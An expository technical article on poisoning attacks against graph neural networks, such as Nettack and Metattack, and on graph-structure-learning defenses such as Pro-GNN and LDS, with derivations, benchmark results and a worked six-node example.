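# Graph structure learning as a defense against poisoned graphs: Pro-GNN and related methods

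## Graph neural networks and poisoned edges

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that makes predictions about the items in a network, using both the data on each item and the links between items. An attacker who adds a few false links before training can make the model misclassify items whose own data is unchanged. Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, give the example of fraudsters who fake connections to high-credit customers to fool a credit-scoring system.

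One family of defenses assumes that the links in the input graph may be poisoned and learns a corrected set while training the classifier. The best known is Pro-GNN, which Jin, Ma and colleagues introduced in *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* (2020). Pro-GNN searches for a graph that is sparse and low-rank and that links nodes with similar features. It favors these properties because of how early attacks changed graphs.

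### Classifying papers by their citations

Most of the research uses citation networks. Each node is a paper, each edge is a citation, and each paper's features record which words from a fixed vocabulary it contains. The task is to assign every paper a topic when only some papers are labeled. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) ignored the direction of citations and used labels from only 20 papers per topic, about 5% of all papers in the Cora dataset. Training still used the words and citations of every paper, including those the model had to classify, which is called the transductive setting.

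The model they proposed, the graph convolutional network (GCN), is still the standard one in this literature. Let $A$ be the adjacency matrix, with $A_{ij}=1$ if papers $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise, and let $X$ hold the features, one row per paper. The two-layer GCN computes

$$Z=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat A\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\hat A X W^{(0)}\right)W^{(1)}\right),\qquad \hat A=\tilde D^{-1/2}(A+I)\tilde D^{-1/2}.$$

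Adding the identity matrix $I$ links every node to itself, and the diagonal matrix $\tilde D$ holds each node's number of links, including the self-link. Multiplying by $\hat A$ replaces each node's features with a weighted sum, close to an average, of its own features and its neighbors' features. In the sum for node $i$, neighbor $j$ gets weight $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_i\tilde d_j}$. The matrices $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$ are the learned parameters, ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and softmax turns the final scores into class probabilities. Averaging over neighbors helps because papers mostly cite papers on their own topic, a tendency called homophily.

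If an attacker adds a citation between a paper on neural networks and a paper on learning theory, each paper's average in the first layer includes the other's words. In the second layer, each paper's neighbors include those contaminated averages in their own. The false edge also raises the link count of its two endpoints, which lowers the weight on all their genuine links, so predictions can shift for any node within two steps of either endpoint. Papers in Cora have about four links on average, so one false link contributes a sizable share of a typical paper's average. If the edge is present during training, it also affects $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$, which all nodes share.

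Papers on defenses often use the same four graphs. Three are citation networks, and the fourth, Polblogs, is a network of US political blogs with no node features. Jin and colleagues list the sizes below for each graph's largest connected component, which attack and defense papers normally keep.

| Graph | Classes | Features per node | Edges | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polblogs | 2 | none | 16,714 | 1,222 |
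| Citeseer | 6 | 3,703 | 3,668 | 2,110 |
| Cora | 7 | 1,433 | 5,069 | 2,485 |
| Pubmed | 3 | 500 | 44,338 | 19,717 |

These graphs are small by practical standards. Several papers also use Cora-ML, a different graph related to Cora, with 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges in its largest component. Results on Cora and Cora-ML are not interchangeable.

### The attacker's problem

A poisoning attack alters the graph before training. Write $A_0$ for the clean adjacency matrix and $A$ for the one the defender receives. The attacker then faces a problem with two levels:

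$$\max_{A\in\Phi(A_0)}\ \mathcal L_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(A,X)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathcal L_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(A,X)\big).$$

The first part describes the attacker, who alters the graph so that the model trained on it makes as many errors as possible. The second part describes the defender, who trains the model $f$ on the altered graph and obtains parameters $\theta^*$. The attacker may produce any graph in $\Phi(A_0)$, which usually contains the graphs that differ from $A_0$ in at most $\Delta$ edges. Papers often state this budget as a share of all edges, called the perturbation rate. On Cora, a 5% rate is about 250 edges.

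In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the graph after the defender has trained on $A_0$, so $\theta^*$ stays fixed and the attack is easier to compute than a poisoning attack. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) argue in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* that evasion is less realistic than poisoning in the transductive setting, where the model's owner trains on whatever graph is available.

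Poisoning can do most of its damage through the parameters. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, poisoned Cora-ML by changing 25% of its edges and then mixed clean and poisoned parts. Parameters from the clean graph still reached an accuracy of 0.83 on the poisoned graph, against 0.85 on the clean one. Parameters from the poisoned graph managed only 0.52 even when the researchers gave them the clean graph back. (Their algorithm had optimized the changes to spoil training, so the test does not show that evasion attacks are weak.)

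Practical attacks approximate the two-level problem because solving it exactly is infeasible. The number of possible attacks grows roughly as $N^{2\Delta}$ for $N$ nodes, and evaluating each one properly takes a full training run. Edges are also either present or absent, so an attacker can't make the small continuous changes that attacks on images rely on.

### Nettack and Metattack

Nettack, from Zügner and colleagues, tries to change the prediction for one chosen node. It first trains a surrogate model, a stand-in for the real classifier, on the clean graph. The surrogate is a GCN with the ReLU removed, which reduces it to $\mathrm{softmax}(\hat A^2XW)$. With $W$ fixed, Nettack scores each permitted edge change by the target node's highest wrong-class score minus its original-class score after the change. It makes the change with the highest score, recomputes and repeats until it uses up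 its budget of changes. The search is fast because each relevant entry of $\hat A^2$ can be updated in constant time after an edge flip. Nettack also uses a deliberately strict statistical test to reject edge changes that would noticeably alter the distribution of node degrees (the number of links each node has). It can alter features as well as edges, and it can attack the target indirectly, through other nodes that the attacker controls.

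Metattack, from Zügner and Günnemann, aims to reduce accuracy across the whole graph, and it accounts for training, whereas Nettack keeps the parameters fixed. It treats the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter, like a learning rate, but tunes it to make the model worse. Metattack trains the simplified GCN for 100 steps of gradient descent, then differentiates the final loss back through those steps. This gives a gradient $g_{uv}$ for each pair of nodes, which estimates how the loss after training would respond to a change in that entry of the matrix. The score of a flip is $g_{uv}(1-2A_{uv})$, where the second factor reverses the sign for existing edges because the attacker can only delete those. Metattack flips the best-scoring pair that satisfies the constraints, then retrains from scratch before choosing the next. The attacker does not know the true labels of the unlabeled nodes, so the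 strongest version, Meta-Self, uses the simplified GCN's predictions instead.

At a 5% perturbation rate, Meta-Self raised the GCN's error from 16.6% to 24.5% on Cora-ML, from 28.5% to 34.6% on Citeseer and from 6.4% to 22.5% on Polblogs. On Citeseer, the GCN then performed worse than a classifier that used the papers' words but not their citations.

A graph-free baseline is a useful minimum standard for defenses because changes to the edges cannot affect it. If a defense scores below this baseline, discarding the edges would have worked better, even if it beats the undefended GCN. Jin and colleagues built such a baseline by giving the GCN an empty adjacency matrix, which turns it into an ordinary neural network on the features. With 25% of edges changed by Metattack, the undefended GCN scored 47.5% on Cora and the graph-free version scored 62.1%. On Pubmed, the scores were 75.5% and 84.1%.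 On Polblogs, which has two classes and no node features, the baseline does little better than random guessing.

### Transferred and adaptive attacks

Both attacks, in their usual form, optimize against a simplified GCN with no defense. The experimenter then trains a different model on the resulting graph, which makes this a transferred attack. The survey by Jin, Li and colleagues classes both as gray-box, meaning that the attacker has the graph, the features and the training labels but not the victim's parameters.

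Attacks transfer between undefended models. The same poisoned Cora-ML graph that reduced the GCN's accuracy also raised the error of DeepWalk, a method that uses neither node features nor graph convolutions, from 20.3% to 28.1%. If a defended model withstands a transferred attack, however, it may be robust, or it may just be good at removing the kind of edge that harms an undefended GCN.

An adaptive attack optimizes against the defense itself, with full knowledge of how it works. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) note that any attack gives only an upper bound on a model's robustness, since a better attack may exist, and that attacks transferred from another model tend to give a loose bound. They found that adaptive attacks removed much of the reported benefit of seven popular defenses, including Pro-GNN. They also note that transferred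 attacks still matter for security, because a real adversary is unlikely to know everything about the model and the data.

### What the early attacks did to graphs

Pro-GNN and its predecessors rely on two patterns in how these attacks change edges. The attacks add far more edges than they delete, and most of the added edges connect dissimilar nodes. *Are All Edges Necessary?* (2022), a later paper on cleaning graphs, treats both patterns as generally accepted.

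In a typical case from *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019), Nettack targeted a paper with three links. It deleted the target's link to a paper with a similar vocabulary and added links to two papers that shared no words with it. Zügner and Günnemann found that about 80% of Metattack's changes to Cora-ML added edges, and that 71% of all changes were new edges between nodes of different classes. Jin and colleagues compared features directly and found that Metattack tends to connect nodes whose features differ widely.

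The other regularity is that the adjacency matrix $A$ of a clean graph tends to be close to low-rank. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that can be chosen so that none is a linear combination of the others. In a graph made of tightly connected communities, many nodes share most of their neighbors, so many rows are nearly the same and a few patterns describe most of the matrix. The singular values measure how much each pattern contributes. A false edge between two communities gives a row an entry that similar rows lack. Jin and colleagues found that the rank of $A$ rises quickly and its singular values grow as Metattack proceeds. They also found that removing adversarial edges from the poisoned graph lowers the rank faster than removing normal ones.

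Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues (2020) found in *All You Need Is Low (Rank)* that Nettack barely changes a graph's large singular values and mostly affects the small ones. They explain that changing $n$ edges around a single node adds a star-shaped pattern whose largest singular value is $\sqrt n$, which is small compared with the graph's leading singular values when the node has few links. *Efficient Low-Rank GNN Defense Against Structural Attacks* (2023) describes both Nettack and Metattack as acting on the small singular values, but the star argument covers only Nettack because Metattack spreads its changes over the whole graph.

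These regularities explain less of the damage than one might hope. Zügner and Günnemann tested a cruder attack that knows every true label and randomly either deletes an edge within a class or adds one between classes. At a 5% perturbation rate, it raised the GCN's error on Cora-ML only to 18.0%, against 24.5% for Meta-Self, so linking unlike nodes accounts for at most part of Metattack's harm. They also compared the inserted edges with the original ones on path length, centrality and node degree, and found no clear separation. Mujkanovic and colleagues add that if a defense filters edges by such patterns, an attacker who knows the filter can restrict the search to edges that pass it.

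### Cleaning the graph once, before training

Two earlier defenses each used one of these regularities to clean the graph once, then trained an ordinary GCN on the result.

The first, from Wu and colleagues, deletes edges between dissimilar nodes. For two papers $u$ and $v$ it computes the Jaccard similarity

$$J_{u,v}=\frac{M_{11}}{M_{01}+M_{10}+M_{11}},$$

where $M_{11}$ counts the words both papers contain and $M_{01}$ and $M_{10}$ count the words that only one of them contains. The rule in their experiments was to drop every edge with a similarity of exactly zero. That takes one pass over the edges and cost almost nothing on clean graphs: accuracy went from 80.9% to 80.7% on the graph they call Cora-ML, and from 69.5% to 69.6% on Citeseer. Against Nettack, the share of 40 target nodes that the GCN classified correctly rose from 2.5% to 60% on the first graph and to 77.5% on the second.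 The method needs node features, so it has nothing to work with on Polblogs.

The second defense, from Entezari and colleagues, computes the singular value decomposition of the adjacency matrix and rebuilds the matrix from only the ten largest singular values. They treated the feature matrix the same way. Under Nettack, the share of target nodes classified correctly rose from 2% to 64% on Citeseer and from 1% to 59% on Cora-ML. On clean Cora-ML, the share fell from 82% to 76% because genuine edges also contribute to the small singular values that the method discards. When Entezari and colleagues adapted Nettack's changes to act on the large singular values, the defended GCN classified only 31% of the Citeseer targets correctly. They found it somewhat reassuring that this attack changed the degree distribution enough for a statistical test to detect.

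Both steps are still standard baselines. *AHSG* (2024) proposes a newer attack and tests it on both of them and on Pro-GNN. Jin and colleagues objected that one round of simple cleaning cannot undo a carefully built attack on the whole graph, and that cleaning a graph without regard to the classifier may not produce the best graph for that classifier.

Before settling on deletion, Wu and colleagues tried a method closer to Pro-GNN. They let the GCN learn a weight for each edge of a graph poisoned by Nettack, with no other change to the training. The undefended model had misclassified the target node with a confidence of 0.998. With learned weights, the GCN classified it correctly with a confidence of 0.912, and most of the edges between dissimilar papers received low weights. They tested this on a single node, chosen because the model had classified it with the highest confidence on the clean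 graph. They then dropped the learned weights, reasoning that the extra parameters might hurt speed and accuracy and that deleting the edges between dissimilar papers would probably work just as well.

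## How Pro-GNN learns the graph and the classifier together

In their trial on a single node, Wu and colleagues learned the edge weights from the classification loss alone. Pro-GNN learns a weight for every pair of nodes and adds penalties that favor graphs resembling clean ones. Jin and colleagues write $S$ for the learned adjacency matrix, which replaces the received matrix $A$ inside the GCN. They look for the $S$ and the GCN parameters $\theta$ that minimize

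$$\|A-S\|_F^2+\alpha\|S\|_1+\beta\|S\|_*+\gamma\,\mathcal L_{\text{GNN}}(\theta,S,X)+\lambda\,\mathrm{tr}(X^\top\hat L X),$$

where $S$ must be symmetric, with every entry between 0 and 1. The squared Frobenius norm $\|A-S\|_F^2$ adds up the squared differences between the entries of the two matrices. The $\ell_1$ norm $\|S\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of the entries of $S$, and the nuclear norm $\|S\|_*$ adds up its singular values. $\mathcal L_{\text{GNN}}$ is the usual classification loss on the labeled nodes. The last term measures how much features differ across links, through a matrix $\hat L$ that depends on $S$. The defender sets the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ in advance.

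| Term | What lowers it | Result if it acted alone |
|---|---|---|
| $\|A-S\|_F^2$ | Staying close to the received graph | $S=A$, false edges included |
| $\alpha\|S\|_1$ | Less total edge weight | The empty graph |
| $\beta\|S\|_*$ | Smaller singular values, and so lower rank | The empty graph |
| $\lambda\,\mathrm{tr}(X^\top\hat LX)$ | Moving weight to links between similar nodes | The empty graph |
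| $\gamma\,\mathcal L_{\text{GNN}}$ | Correct, confident predictions on labeled nodes | Any graph that fits the training labels |

Jin and colleagues point out that infinite $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ give $S=0$. This turns the GCN into the graph-free baseline. Part of Pro-GNN's gain on a heavily poisoned graph could therefore come from relying less on edges in general, rather than from distinguishing false edges from genuine ones.

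The labels alone could not determine $S$, so nearly everything about the learned graph has to come from $A$ and the penalties. On Cora, $S$ has 2,485² entries, or about 6.2 million, and symmetry only halves the number that can vary freely. By comparison, a GCN with 16 hidden units, the size Mujkanovic and colleagues list for Pro-GNN, has about 23,000 parameters. Jin and colleagues train on 10% of the nodes, which gives about 250 labels.

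### Where the objective comes from

The first three terms come from *Estimation of Simultaneously Sparse and Low Rank Matrices* by Richard, Savalle and Vayatis (2012). They wanted to recover matrices that are block-diagonal once the rows are in the right order, such as the adjacency matrix of a social network that splits into groups. One of their examples was a noisy graph with irrelevant and missing edges. They argued that such problems need both a sparsity penalty and a low-rank penalty, because a low-rank estimate is usually not sparse and a sparsity penalty ignores the matrix's overall structure.

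They tested this on Facebook friendships at one university by flipping edges at random and measuring how well each method ranked the true links, using the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). With 20% of edges flipped, the two penalties together scored 0.900 and the nuclear norm alone scored 0.885. With 5% flipped, the scores were 0.9293 and 0.9291, so adding the sparsity penalty made almost no difference.

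Richard and colleagues also proved a bound on the error. Suppose $A=S_0+\varepsilon$, where $S_0$ is the true matrix and $\varepsilon$ is noise, and suppose the penalties are large enough compared with the noise. In Pro-GNN's notation, the estimate $\hat S$ that minimizes the first three terms then satisfies

$$\|\hat S-S_0\|_F^2\le\left(\tfrac{\sqrt2+1}{2}\,\beta\sqrt{\mathrm{rank}(S_0)}+\alpha\sqrt{\|S_0\|_0}\right)^2,$$

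where $\|S_0\|_0$ counts the nonzero entries. For given penalties, the bound is tightest when the true matrix is both low-rank and sparse, which is the case for using the two penalties together. But the theorem assumes that the entries of $\varepsilon$ are independent with mean zero. Metattack mostly adds edges and chooses each one in light of those it has already changed, so its noise meets neither condition. The theorem therefore supports Pro-GNN as a way to clean up random errors and gives no guarantee against an attacker.

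### Shrinking entries and shrinking singular values

The $\ell_1$ norm and the nuclear norm both have a kink at zero. The kink lets them produce entries and singular values of exactly zero, but it also means that they have no gradient there. Pro-GNN handles them with proximal operators instead. For a penalty $R$ and a starting matrix $Z$, the proximal operator is

$$\mathrm{prox}_R(Z)=\arg\min_S\ \tfrac12\|S-Z\|_F^2+R(S),$$

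the matrix that best balances closeness to $Z$ against a low penalty. Both of Pro-GNN's penalties have simple solutions.

Take $R(S)=t\|S\|_1$ first. The problem splits into one small problem per entry, which is to minimize $\tfrac12(s-z)^2+t|s|$. If the best $s$ is positive, setting the derivative to zero gives $s=z-t$, which is possible only if $z>t$. If it is negative, $s=z+t$, which requires $z<-t$. When $z$ lies between $-t$ and $t$, moving away from zero in either direction raises the total, so $s=0$. Together these cases give

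$$s=\mathrm{sgn}(z)\,\max(|z|-t,\,0).$$

Every entry moves toward zero by $t$, and any entry smaller than $t$ disappears.

For $R(S)=t\|S\|_*$, let $Z=U\,\mathrm{diag}(\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_n)V^\top$ be the singular value decomposition, and let $s_1,\dots,s_n$ be the unknown singular values of $S$. Expanding the square gives

$$\tfrac12\|S-Z\|_F^2=\tfrac12\sum_i s_i^2+\tfrac12\sum_i\sigma_i^2-\langle S,Z\rangle,$$

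where $\langle S,Z\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. This is the only part that depends on the singular vectors of $S$. By von Neumann's trace inequality it is at most $\sum_i s_i\sigma_i$, and $S$ reaches that maximum when it has the same singular vectors as $Z$. What remains is to minimize $\tfrac12(s_i-\sigma_i)^2+ts_i$ for each $i$ with $s_i\ge0$. That is the earlier one-entry problem again, so

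$$\mathrm{prox}_{t\|\cdot\|_*}(Z)=U\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\max(\sigma_i-t,\,0)\big)V^\top.$$

These formulas also give the effect of each penalty when it is combined with the distance term alone. The thresholds are then $\alpha/2$ and $\beta/2$, because Pro-GNN's distance term lacks the factor of ½.

Because the entries of $A$ are all 0 or 1, minimizing $\|A-S\|_F^2+\alpha\|S\|_1$ gives every existing edge, genuine or false, the same weight $1-\alpha/2$ and leaves every missing edge at zero. Once $\alpha$ reaches 2, all the edge weights are zero. On its own, the sparsity penalty can only make the GCN rely less on neighbors overall, because the self-link that the GCN adds keeps its full weight. The penalty can separate edges only after some other term has given them different weights.

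The nuclear norm is more selective. It lowers every singular value by $\beta/2$ and sets those below $\beta/2$ to zero. Unlike Entezari and colleagues' defense, it also shrinks the large singular values. Jin and colleagues consider this a benefit because Metattack enlarges the singular values. The nuclear norm also empties the graph if $\beta/2$ exceeds the largest singular value.

### Feature smoothness

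The feature term is easiest to read in its simpler, unnormalized form. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of node degrees in the learned graph, $d_i=\sum_jS_{ij}$, and let $L=D-S$, a matrix known as the graph Laplacian. Then

$$\mathrm{tr}(X^\top LX)=\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}S_{ij}\|x_i-x_j\|^2.$$

Each link adds a penalty equal to its weight times the squared distance between its endpoints' features. Since the weights cannot be negative, this works like the sparsity penalty with a separate coefficient for each pair of nodes, and the coefficient is largest for papers with very different features.

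If features record only whether a word is present, $\|x_i-x_j\|^2$ is the number of words that appear in only one of the two papers. Unlike the Jaccard similarity that Wu and colleagues used, it does not count shared words. Two papers with 30 words each, 15 of them shared, have a squared distance of 30. Two papers with 10 words each and none shared have a squared distance of only 20, although the Jaccard rule would cut the link between this second pair and keep the link between the first.

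Jin and colleagues use the normalized matrix $\hat L=D^{-1/2}LD^{-1/2}$ so that the term does not depend on how many links a node has. It replaces $\|x_i-x_j\|^2$ with

$$\left\|\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}-\frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right\|^2.$$

With normalization, halving every weight in $S$ leaves the penalty unchanged because every degree halves too. The penalty therefore depends mostly on how weight is distributed among links, although it is still zero for the empty graph. It also penalizes a link between two papers with identical words if one has more links than the other.

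For Polblogs, Jin and colleagues use the identity matrix in place of the missing features. This makes every pair of nodes equally far apart, so the unnormalized feature-smoothness term reduces to another sparsity penalty. For this graph, they report only the version with $\lambda=0$, which they call Pro-GNN-fs.

### Why the classifier's loss is in the objective

Pro-GNN could have learned $S$ from the other four terms and then trained a GCN on the result. Jin and colleagues combine the steps partly because they object to cleaning a graph without regard to the classifier. They also argue that since attackers try to raise $\mathcal L_{\text{GNN}}$, changing the graph to lower it should help undo the attack. Their ablations compare the joint and two-stage versions directly.

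The attacker and the defender use different losses, which weakens the argument about undoing attacks. The defender can compute the loss only on labeled nodes, while Metattack's strongest version uses the loss on unlabeled nodes. Metattack also does much of its damage through the parameters the GCN learns. Once a GCN has fitted its training labels with the false edges in place, its training loss is already low, so the gradient does little to remove those edges.

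Joint training may still help because the graph starts changing before the parameters settle, so the GCN never trains to completion on the poisoned graph. If the penalties weaken the false edges early enough, the parameters have less opportunity to adapt to them. This depends on the penalties finding the right edges, since the classifier's gradient is least reliable at the start.

### The algorithm, step by step

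Minimizing over $S$ and $\theta$ at once is hard, so Pro-GNN alternates between them:

1. Set $S=A$ and choose random GCN parameters $\theta$.
2. Take a gradient step on the three smooth terms, $S\leftarrow S-\eta\nabla_S\big(\|S-A\|_F^2+\gamma\mathcal L_{\text{GNN}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{tr}(X^\top\hat LX)\big)$, where $\eta$ is the graph's learning rate.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition of $S$ and lower every singular value by $\eta\beta$, stopping at zero.
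4. Move every entry of $S$ toward zero by $\eta\alpha$, stopping at zero.
5. Replace $S$ with $(S+S^\top)/2$, then set negative entries to 0 and entries above 1 to 1.
6. Hold $S$ fixed and train the GCN on it for $\tau$ gradient steps.
7. Repeat from step 2 until a stopping condition holds, then return both $S$ and $\theta$.

On the first pass, $S$ equals $A$, so the distance term has zero gradient, and the classifier's gradient comes from a network with random parameters. On later passes, the distance term closes a fraction $2\eta$ of the gap between each entry and its value in $A$. Step 2 can also give weight to pairs of nodes with no edge in $A$, so in principle Pro-GNN can restore genuine links that the attacker deleted.

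Each pass changes the graph only slightly. Mujkanovic and colleagues list $\eta=0.01$ and $\tau=2$ for the untuned version. In their sensitivity tests, Jin and colleagues varied $\beta$ from 0 to 5 and $\alpha$ from 0.00025 to 0.064. With $\eta=0.01$, one pass removes at most 0.05 from a singular value and at most 0.00064 from an entry. The reductions build up over many passes until the distance term, which pulls the graph back toward $A$, balances them. With only the nuclear norm and the distance term, this happens when each singular value has fallen by $\beta/2$, or to zero. Training takes a lot of compute because step 3 needs a full singular value decomposition on every pass.

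Steps 3 and 4 each compute the exact proximal step for one penalty, but applying them in turn does not give the exact proximal step for the sum $\beta\|S\|_*+\alpha\|S\|_1$. The standard method, forward-backward splitting, alternates a gradient step with a proximal step and handles only one non-differentiable penalty. Richard and colleagues described two ways to handle both. The first applies the proximal operators in parallel to separate copies of the matrix and averages the results. It converges under mild conditions if the step size is small enough. The second applies the operators in sequence and needs less memory. They called it incremental proximal descent, credited it to earlier work by Bertsekas and used it in their own experiments.

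Pro-GNN uses the serial method. Richard and colleagues assumed that the smooth part of the objective is convex, but the loss of a two-layer GCN is not convex in $S$, so their convergence statement for the parallel method would not apply to Pro-GNN's objective either. In practice, $S$ is whatever the alternation had reached when it stopped, and it may not minimize the objective.

### Six nodes and one false edge

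A small example shows what the shrinkage steps do to a false edge. The graph has two groups of three nodes, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and each node links to itself and to the other two in its group. The adjacency matrix has two 3×3 blocks of ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each block has one nonzero singular value, equal to 3, so the matrix has rank 2 and a nuclear norm of 6.

Now the attacker links nodes 3 and 4. The two groups are mirror images, so each eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue has the form $(a,a,b,\pm b,\pm a,\pm a)$. Nodes 1 and 3 then give the equations

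$$\mu a=2a+b,\qquad \mu b=2a+b\pm b,$$

where $\mu$ is the eigenvalue. The plus sign leads to $\mu^2-4\mu+2=0$, with solutions $2\pm\sqrt2$. The minus sign leads to $\mu^2-2\mu-2=0$, with solutions $1\pm\sqrt3$. For a symmetric matrix the singular values are the absolute values of the eigenvalues, which here are 3.41, 2.73, 0.73 and 0.59. One false edge has raised the rank from 2 to 4 and the nuclear norm from 6 to $4+2\sqrt3$, or about 7.46.

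The table follows the matrix as the singular values shrink by 0.8 and the entries then shrink by 0.2.

| | With the false edge | Singular values shrunk by 0.8 | Entries then shrunk by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False edge 3–4 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Genuine links of nodes 3 and 4 to their own group | 1 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Genuine links 1–2 and 5–6 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Node 3 to nodes 5 and 6; node 4 to nodes 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |
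| Nodes 1 and 2 to nodes 5 and 6 | 0 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Nonzero singular values | 3.41, 2.73, 0.73, 0.59 | 2.61, 1.93 | 1.73, 1.53, 0.19, 0.11 |

The first shrinkage removes the two small singular values and restores rank 2. It lowers the false edge's weight much more than the genuine edges' weights, because the false edge depends more on the removed patterns. It also creates four weak edges that were in neither the clean graph nor the poisoned one. In a rank-2 matrix every row is a combination of the same two patterns, so node 3 cannot keep an edge to node 4 without gaining weak edges to node 4's group.

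The entrywise shrinkage removes these faint links, but it also brings the rank back to 4. Clipping would do the same if step 5 came straight after the first shrinkage, because it would set the −0.05 entries to zero. The new singular values are small, so the graph is still close to low-rank, but the $S$ that Pro-GNN passes to the GCN generally isn't strictly low-rank.

Shrinking the entries first and the singular values second gives a different result, a matrix of rank 2 with the false edge at 0.34 and the faint links at 0.14. Because the order matters, applying the two shrinkages in sequence is not generally an exact step for the combined penalty.

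The false edge survives in both cases. Node 4's weight in node 3's normalized sum falls from 0.25 in the poisoned graph to about 0.13 after both shrinkages. Normalization cancels much of the overall loss of weight, so the protection comes from the false edge losing proportionally more weight than the genuine links.

In this example, the shrinkage of 0.8 is more realistic than the shrinkage of 0.2. If only the distance term opposes the shrinkage, 0.8 corresponds to $\beta=1.6$, well within the range that Jin and colleagues tried, while 0.2 corresponds to $\alpha=0.4$, about six times the largest value they tried. At $\alpha=0.064$, the entries lose only about 0.03, so faint links of 0.18 would survive unless the feature term or the classifier's loss removed them.

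The self-links matter even more. They simplify the arithmetic, but Pro-GNN's $S$ starts without them because the GCN adds them later. Without self-links, the two clean groups already have rank 6 and a nuclear norm of 8, and the false edge raises the norm only to 8.29. Shrinking the singular values by 0.8 then leaves the false edge at 0.67 and the genuine links at 0.44 to 0.55, so the false edge is stronger than the genuine links when it should be weaker.

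With two larger groups of ten fully linked nodes, again without self-links, the same shrinkage weakens the false edge more than the genuine links, leaving the false edge at 0.67 and the genuine links at 0.84 to 0.88. The nuclear norm can thus pick out a false edge between large, dense communities, but in small groups it may weaken the genuine links more. Cora is sparse, so many of its neighborhoods may be too small or too loosely connected for this penalty to work well without the other penalties.

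### Where the code differs from the paper

Jin and colleagues released Pro-GNN in DeepRobust, their library of attacks and defenses. Mujkanovic and colleagues followed that implementation exactly in their tests. As they describe it, the implementation differs from the published algorithm in several details.

The code adds momentum to the gradient step on $S$, so each step also carries over part of the previous ones. It adds $10^{-3}$ to every degree in the feature term to prevent division by zero when a node loses all its links. Their description gives the distance term an adjustable weight and the classifier's loss none, while the paper does the reverse. The two versions differ only in scale if the other weights and the learning rate are adjusted to match, so settings from one do not transfer directly to the other.

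The published algorithm makes $S$ symmetric on every pass. Mujkanovic and colleagues describe an update that ends by clamping the entries between 0 and 1 and doesn't average $S$ with its transpose. The classifier's gradient for $S_{ij}$ generally differs from its gradient for $S_{ji}$, so without that averaging, the two entries can end up as different weights for the same pair of papers, although the original citation graph is undirected.

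The paper is also inconsistent about the weight $\gamma$, which appears in the full objective and in the algorithm but is missing from the formula for the graph update between them. The algorithm is the version to follow when reimplementing the method.

For each dataset, the published scripts use the same hyperparameters at every perturbation rate, according to GitPedia's *Pro GNN* (2020), a page generated from the code's documentation. This is a fair way to test a defense because a real defender would not know how many edges the attacker had changed.

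The code stores $S$ as a full matrix of trainable numbers, even though most pairs of nodes have no link. A GitHub user pointed out that a graph with 10,000 nodes would need 100 million parameters. For Pubmed, the largest graph in the original experiments, $S$ has about 389 million entries.

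## Other defenses that learn or rebuild the graph

Pro-GNN learns a dense adjacency matrix under fixed penalties and trains it jointly with the classifier. Other methods drop one or more of these features. Some learn the graph from labels alone, while others rebuild or prune the graph and leave the classifier unchanged. Each relies on an assumption about what separates a genuine edge from a false one.

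### Edges as random variables

Franceschi, Niepert and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Discrete Structures for Graph Neural Networks*, proposed a joint learner called LDS a year before Pro-GNN. They wanted to use GCNs on data with an incomplete or missing graph, and they had no attacker in mind. LDS treats every possible edge as an independent random variable that is present with probability $P_{ij}$. It learns the matrix $P$ by solving a problem with two levels:

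$$\min_{P}\ \mathbb E_{G\sim P}\big[\mathcal L_{\text{val}}(\theta_P,G)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta_P=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{G\sim P}\big[\mathcal L_{\text{train}}(\theta,G)\big],$$

where $G$ is a graph drawn from $P$. The GCN's parameters fit the training labels, and the edge probabilities fit a separate set of validation labels. In Pro-GNN, the graph and the parameters fit the same labels.

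Metattack solves nearly the same problem with the opposite aim, since it changes the graph to raise the loss after training.

LDS starts from $P=A$. At each training step it draws a new graph from $P$ and updates the GCN on it. Every few steps it differentiates the validation loss back through the most recent updates and adjusts $P$, keeping each entry between 0 and 1. Drawing an edge is a yes-or-no event with no useful derivative, so LDS applies the gradient for the drawn graph directly to $P$. This method, called the straight-through estimator, is biased but takes little compute. For the final predictions, LDS averages the GCN's outputs over 16 drawn graphs.

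Franceschi and colleagues also tried alternating single steps on the graph and the parameters, and found this much less accurate in every setting. Pro-GNN alternates too, but its penalties guide the graph even when the classifier's gradient is poor. LDS has no penalty on rank, total edge weight, feature differences or distance from $A$. To limit overfitting, it sets aside half of the validation nodes for early stopping.

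LDS beat the GCN by up to 7 percentage points when edges were deleted at random from Cora and Citeseer. It also improved accuracy on the complete graphs, reaching 84.1% on Cora and 75.0% on Citeseer. The learned graphs had more edges than the originals. On complete Cora, the expected number rose from 5,429 to about 6,276. Adding edges is the right response to missing links, but Nettack and Metattack do damage mostly by adding edges.

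Part of LDS's gain comes from its training schedule rather than the learned graph. Kim and Jang (2026), in *Bilevel Graph Structure Learning, Revisited*, ran LDS with its usual schedule but kept the graph fixed at $A$. On Cora, the ordinary GCN scored 81.10%, the fixed-graph version 81.71% and full LDS 82.75%, so the schedule alone accounts for 37% of the gain. On Citeseer it accounts for 44%.

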